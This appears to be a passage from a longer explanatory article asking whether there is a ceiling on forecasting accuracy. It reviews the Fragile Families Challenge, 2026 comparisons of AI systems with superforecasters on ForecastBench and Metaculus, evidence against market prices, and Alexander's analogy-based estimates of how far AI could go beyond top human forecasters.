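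The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well people could predict individual lives. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, used a study that had followed 4,242 families since the birth of a child. It included nearly 13,000 variables on each family, from surveys up to the child's ninth year. They asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They released the outcomes for half the families for training models and kept the rest for testing.

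The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used modern machine learning. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression did almost as well with only four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age nine. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

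This is strong evidence that existing methods can predict little about a particular child's future from those surveys. The evidence for a permanent ceiling is weaker, because every team had the same information, which stopped six years before the outcomes. It could not include a teacher the child met at twelve, for example, and the entropy ceiling applies only to the information a forecaster has. Later, some of the organisers and their colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and distinguished error that no method could remove with the available data from error caused by having too few cases to learn from.

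With too few families to learn from, all 160 teams could have been stuck at the same level even if better predictions were possible from the same surveys. Suppose a child's grades depend on whether two survey answers match, but neither answer alone helps predict them. A method that adds up the effects of single answers will score zero, however many teams use it. Searching every pair would mean checking about 84 million of them. With only about 2,100 families, some of those pairs would show a correlation of around 0.12 by chance, so a real link weaker than that would be impossible to distinguish from the chance ones.

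### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess, at only a few real-world mental tasks, because many others have a high "irreducible error" and people already perform close to that limit.

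The humans in the prediction may work in teams and use simple automated tools, which makes them harder to beat than one person without such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. They don't set a numerical threshold for "meaningfully", so a reliable AI lead of 0.005 on the Brier score might not count against the prediction.

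*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 questions and found that the best ones were more accurate than the general crowd of forecasters but less accurate than the experts. Models from 2023 had often done no better than guessing.

### The tests of 2026

ForecastBench, the running test described earlier, produced the first widely reported tie between AI systems and superforecasters. In its first round, in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the best language model scored 0.122. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches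 for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. The test therefore didn't establish a difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters, which is a weaker result than showing they are equally accurate. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

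Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The data questions are easier for machines because answering them involves looking up a lot of information. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on those questions by July. The institute thought it more significant that Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

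In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, humans took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win in the summer, according to Alexander's post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places, and the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won the Cup before.

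A win in the Cup is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because each season has only about fifty questions and luck matters a lot. Partway through the summer season, Alexander found that only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and that Preseen's bot had dropped from third to fortieth. Entrants also don't all answer the same questions on the same dates. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions" in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

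Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals for every season so far. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
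| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are based on logarithms of the probabilities, so a lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave what happened a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points would mean 50.13% instead of 50%.

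The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That implies a standard error of about 3 points, so a true lead of 6 points for either side would fit the result. Individual professionals did better than the team score suggests. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

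### Did the humans get a fair contest?

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and haven't taken part since. The AI systems keep improving and answer new questions, so the comparison depends on ForecastBench's adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

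The company also says that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams, so a tie with superforecasters who worked mostly alone does little to test it. FutureEval is a better test, because its professionals count as a team and answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The gap between the bots and the professionals has almost closed there too.

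Good Judgment also complains that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little geopolitical judgment. It would prefer questions that decision-makers ask. The company has a commercial reason to say this, but the point is fair, because the limit on accuracy may differ greatly from one kind of question to another.

Its main evidence is thin. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market in predicting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, and it says that superforecasters have consistently beaten that market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the bank cut rates. A 92% forecast would have had a Brier penalty of only 0.0064, so the superforecasters gained very little by claiming certainty. If the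 bank had not cut rates, their penalty would have been 1, the worst possible.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

Market prices are a useful reference point because they pool what many people know and are well calibrated. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts from four platforms, in which events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily near the ceiling, as the example of Anna's constant 30% forecast showed.

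If a forecaster reliably beat the market price, that would show the price isn't the limit of predictive accuracy. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus looked for such a forecaster among 527 ForecastBench entries. ForecastBench usually shows forecasters the market price from ten days earlier, so an entrant can do fairly well by copying it. After a correction for testing so many entries, 442 did worse than the market and none did better.

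The institute's own baseline models depend heavily on the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying the price exactly, so their own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

Two entries came close to passing the test. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on the Brier score, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. Each result would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested. It is reasonable to give these two more weight than the correction for 527 tests does, because Dominus didn't pick them for their scores and other people had singled them out before the analysis. But the superforecasters' lead comes from only 57 questions, on which they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100.

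The US Senate elections of November 2026 provided another comparison. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on the day before the vote, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races scored 0.086 and those of the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would lead whoever won it. However, 16 races on the same night are not independent tests. The superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. A single correct judgment about the national mood could explain most of that.

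Some evidence suggests that careful forecasters can improve on the market price by 0.01 or 0.02 Brier points, but this is not yet proven. If they can, the best possible accuracy is at least that much better than the market's.

### Why a tie doesn't settle it

If people had already reached the limit, improving machines would catch up with them and then stop, whereas if the limit were far higher, the machines would keep improving. The two cases look the same until the machines have had time to pull ahead.

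Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years. On a Metaculus scale where 100 is roughly a perfect score, he put the best AI systems at about 31 in July 2026 and the top professionals at about 36. He estimated that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate it would match the professionals around the end of 2026, then reach about 42 by July 2027 and about 53 by July 2028. If the human level is the ceiling, it would stay at about 36. Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, extends a similar trend in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) and also gets parity in about December 2026.

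In FutureEval, the bot team gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and only one more by the summer. That one flat season is very weak evidence of a plateau, because the uncertainty in each season's score is much larger than one point. The bots also appeared to fall further behind during the first half of 2025, when language models were improving quickly.

Even a long plateau in accuracy would have more than one explanation, because AI systems learn from human forecasts and many see the market price before they answer. A plateau would be stronger evidence of a limit if systems with different training and no access to prices all stopped at the same score.

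Two fixable faults in AI forecasters suggest that the limit is above both them and the professionals. According to de Neufville, AI forecasters sometimes can't open web pages that people read easily, and they sometimes misapply the rules of probability. If a system with these faults ties with professionals, the same system without them should do slightly better.

People and machines also seem to be good at different things. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a report in which many forecasters said that AI excels at questions with plenty of data and struggles with geopolitical judgment where data are sparse. Suppose humans have a Brier score of 0.10 on diplomacy and 0.14 on economic statistics, and an AI has the reverse. Each averages 0.12. Someone who used the humans' forecasts on diplomacy and the AI's on statistics would score 0.10, so neither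 side can have been at the limit, though this doesn't show how far from it they were.

### Alexander's three estimates

Always saying 50% earns a penalty of 0.25. The professionals on Metaculus beat that by 0.13, so their penalty is about 0.12. An omniscient forecaster would have a penalty of 0, so nobody could improve on the professionals by more than about 0.12. The dispute is over how much of that 0.12 is irreducible.

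Alexander guesses by analogy. He places the average person at about 0 on the Metaculus scale, the best AI forecasters at 30 and professionals at 35. He puts Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, between 40 and 50. He then imagines three possible sizes for the final jump from the best humans to the best possible AI.

- It could equal the jump from a simple statistical model to a prediction market in Goel and colleagues' study. The top score would then be 56.
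- It could equal the jump from ordinary professionals to Samotsvety. The top score would then be 65.
- It could match chess. The best programs can now beat top players after giving up about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to 3. He takes that as three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and applies the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. The top score would then be about 85.

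To show what these scores mean, he considers events that a market priced at 50% and that then happened. He estimates that the best possible AI would have given them 54%, 56% or 62% on average.

These percentages sound unimpressive, but a little algebra shows that they are larger than they look. Take many questions that the market prices at 50%, and suppose half of the events happen. A calibrated forecaster gives each a probability r. Her forecasts average ½, and v is their variance, or how widely they spread around ½. The average of r² is therefore ¼ + v. The average probability she gave to the events that happened is

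(average of r²) ÷ (average of r) = (¼ + v) ÷ ½ = ½ + 2v.

Because she is calibrated, her expected Brier score is the average of r(1 − r), which is

½ − (¼ + v) = ¼ − v.

So if a forecaster gives an average probability of 50% + 2v to the events that happen, their Brier score is v lower than the market's. In the chess estimate, the average is 62%, so v is 0.06 and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

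| Analogy | Top score | Average probability for events that happen | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to market | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

A forecaster could reach 0.19 by dividing the questions the market prices at 50% into two equal groups and giving one a probability of about 75% and the other about 25%. Even under the lowest estimate, she could divide them into groups at 64% and 36%. Most people who rely on forecasts would notice the difference, and so would traders, because a bet that costs 50p and pays £1 if it wins would be worth about 75p in the first case and 64p in the second.

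That is also a reason to doubt the higher estimates, because mispricing on that scale in a large market would make somebody very rich. Alexander did meet a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But people mainly hear from successful gamblers, and the founder said he had already taken most of the easy money. As AI traders correct such errors, the best forecaster's lead over the market will shrink.

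### How much weight can the analogies bear?

Alexander says that nobody can estimate the limit convincingly this way, and that he did some of his conversions with rough arithmetic and help from AI. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

No known mechanism supports the first analogy. A betting market's gain over a simple football model depends on how much bettors know that the model leaves out. A better reasoner's gain in forecasting a war would depend on how much it could learn from public documents, so the two gains would be equal only by coincidence.

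The second depends on a number that Alexander doesn't trust. He gets 65 by placing Samotsvety at 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15. The 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which he calls "something of an advertisement". A reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. That would reduce the gap to 5 points and the estimate to 45. The chess estimate, which uses the same gap, would fall from 85 to between 50 and 55.

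Chess is also a poor model for geopolitical forecasting because both players see the whole board and no dice are involved, so nothing about a position is irreducibly uncertain. Players fall short of perfect play only because they haven't thought well enough. Geopolitical forecasters fall short of a perfect score partly because of secret plans, accidents and decisions that nobody has made yet, which no amount of thought about public information can reveal. The chess figure is evidence that human experts can be far from the best possible reasoning without realising it, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning matters in forecasting.

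The estimates are useful for showing that even a modest-looking ceiling could leave room for valuable improvement, but they are close to worthless as measurements of the ceiling. The possible improvement over the best human teams could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a large part of the remaining 0.12.

### What would replace the analogies?

Forecasters could test for gains of the size Alexander suggests without waiting for a theory. On questions that the market prices at 50%, a true Brier gain of 0.02 would be two standard errors above zero after about 180 independent questions, and a gain of 0.06 after about 50. ForecastBench has thousands of market questions, but Dominus found that half of them have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where forecasters can improve little on the market. A test of uncertain questions would show much faster how much forecasters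 can still improve.

Researchers could also give an AI system ten times as much time to search and think, then a hundred times as much, and see whether its score levels off. Liptay and colleagues' test is well suited to this because every system searches the same library of documents. If the score stopped improving, and combining the system's forecasts with those of a quite different system didn't help either, the score would probably be close to the best possible with that library. If combining them did help, at least one system was missing something in the documents.

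The best measurement would come from a world that can be replayed, such as the strategy game *Freeciv*, which the Forecasting Research Institute already uses to study causal forecasts. Researchers could run the same saved position a thousand times and count how often each outcome follows. That would give the true probabilities, apart from a small sampling error, and show how much of each forecaster's penalty was unavoidable. The limit is lower for a forecaster who sees only part of the map, and researchers could estimate it by replaying many different positions that look the same to her. Real wars and elections can't be replayed, so the most direct evidence there will be whether AI forecasters keep improving after they pass the best human teams on the same questions.
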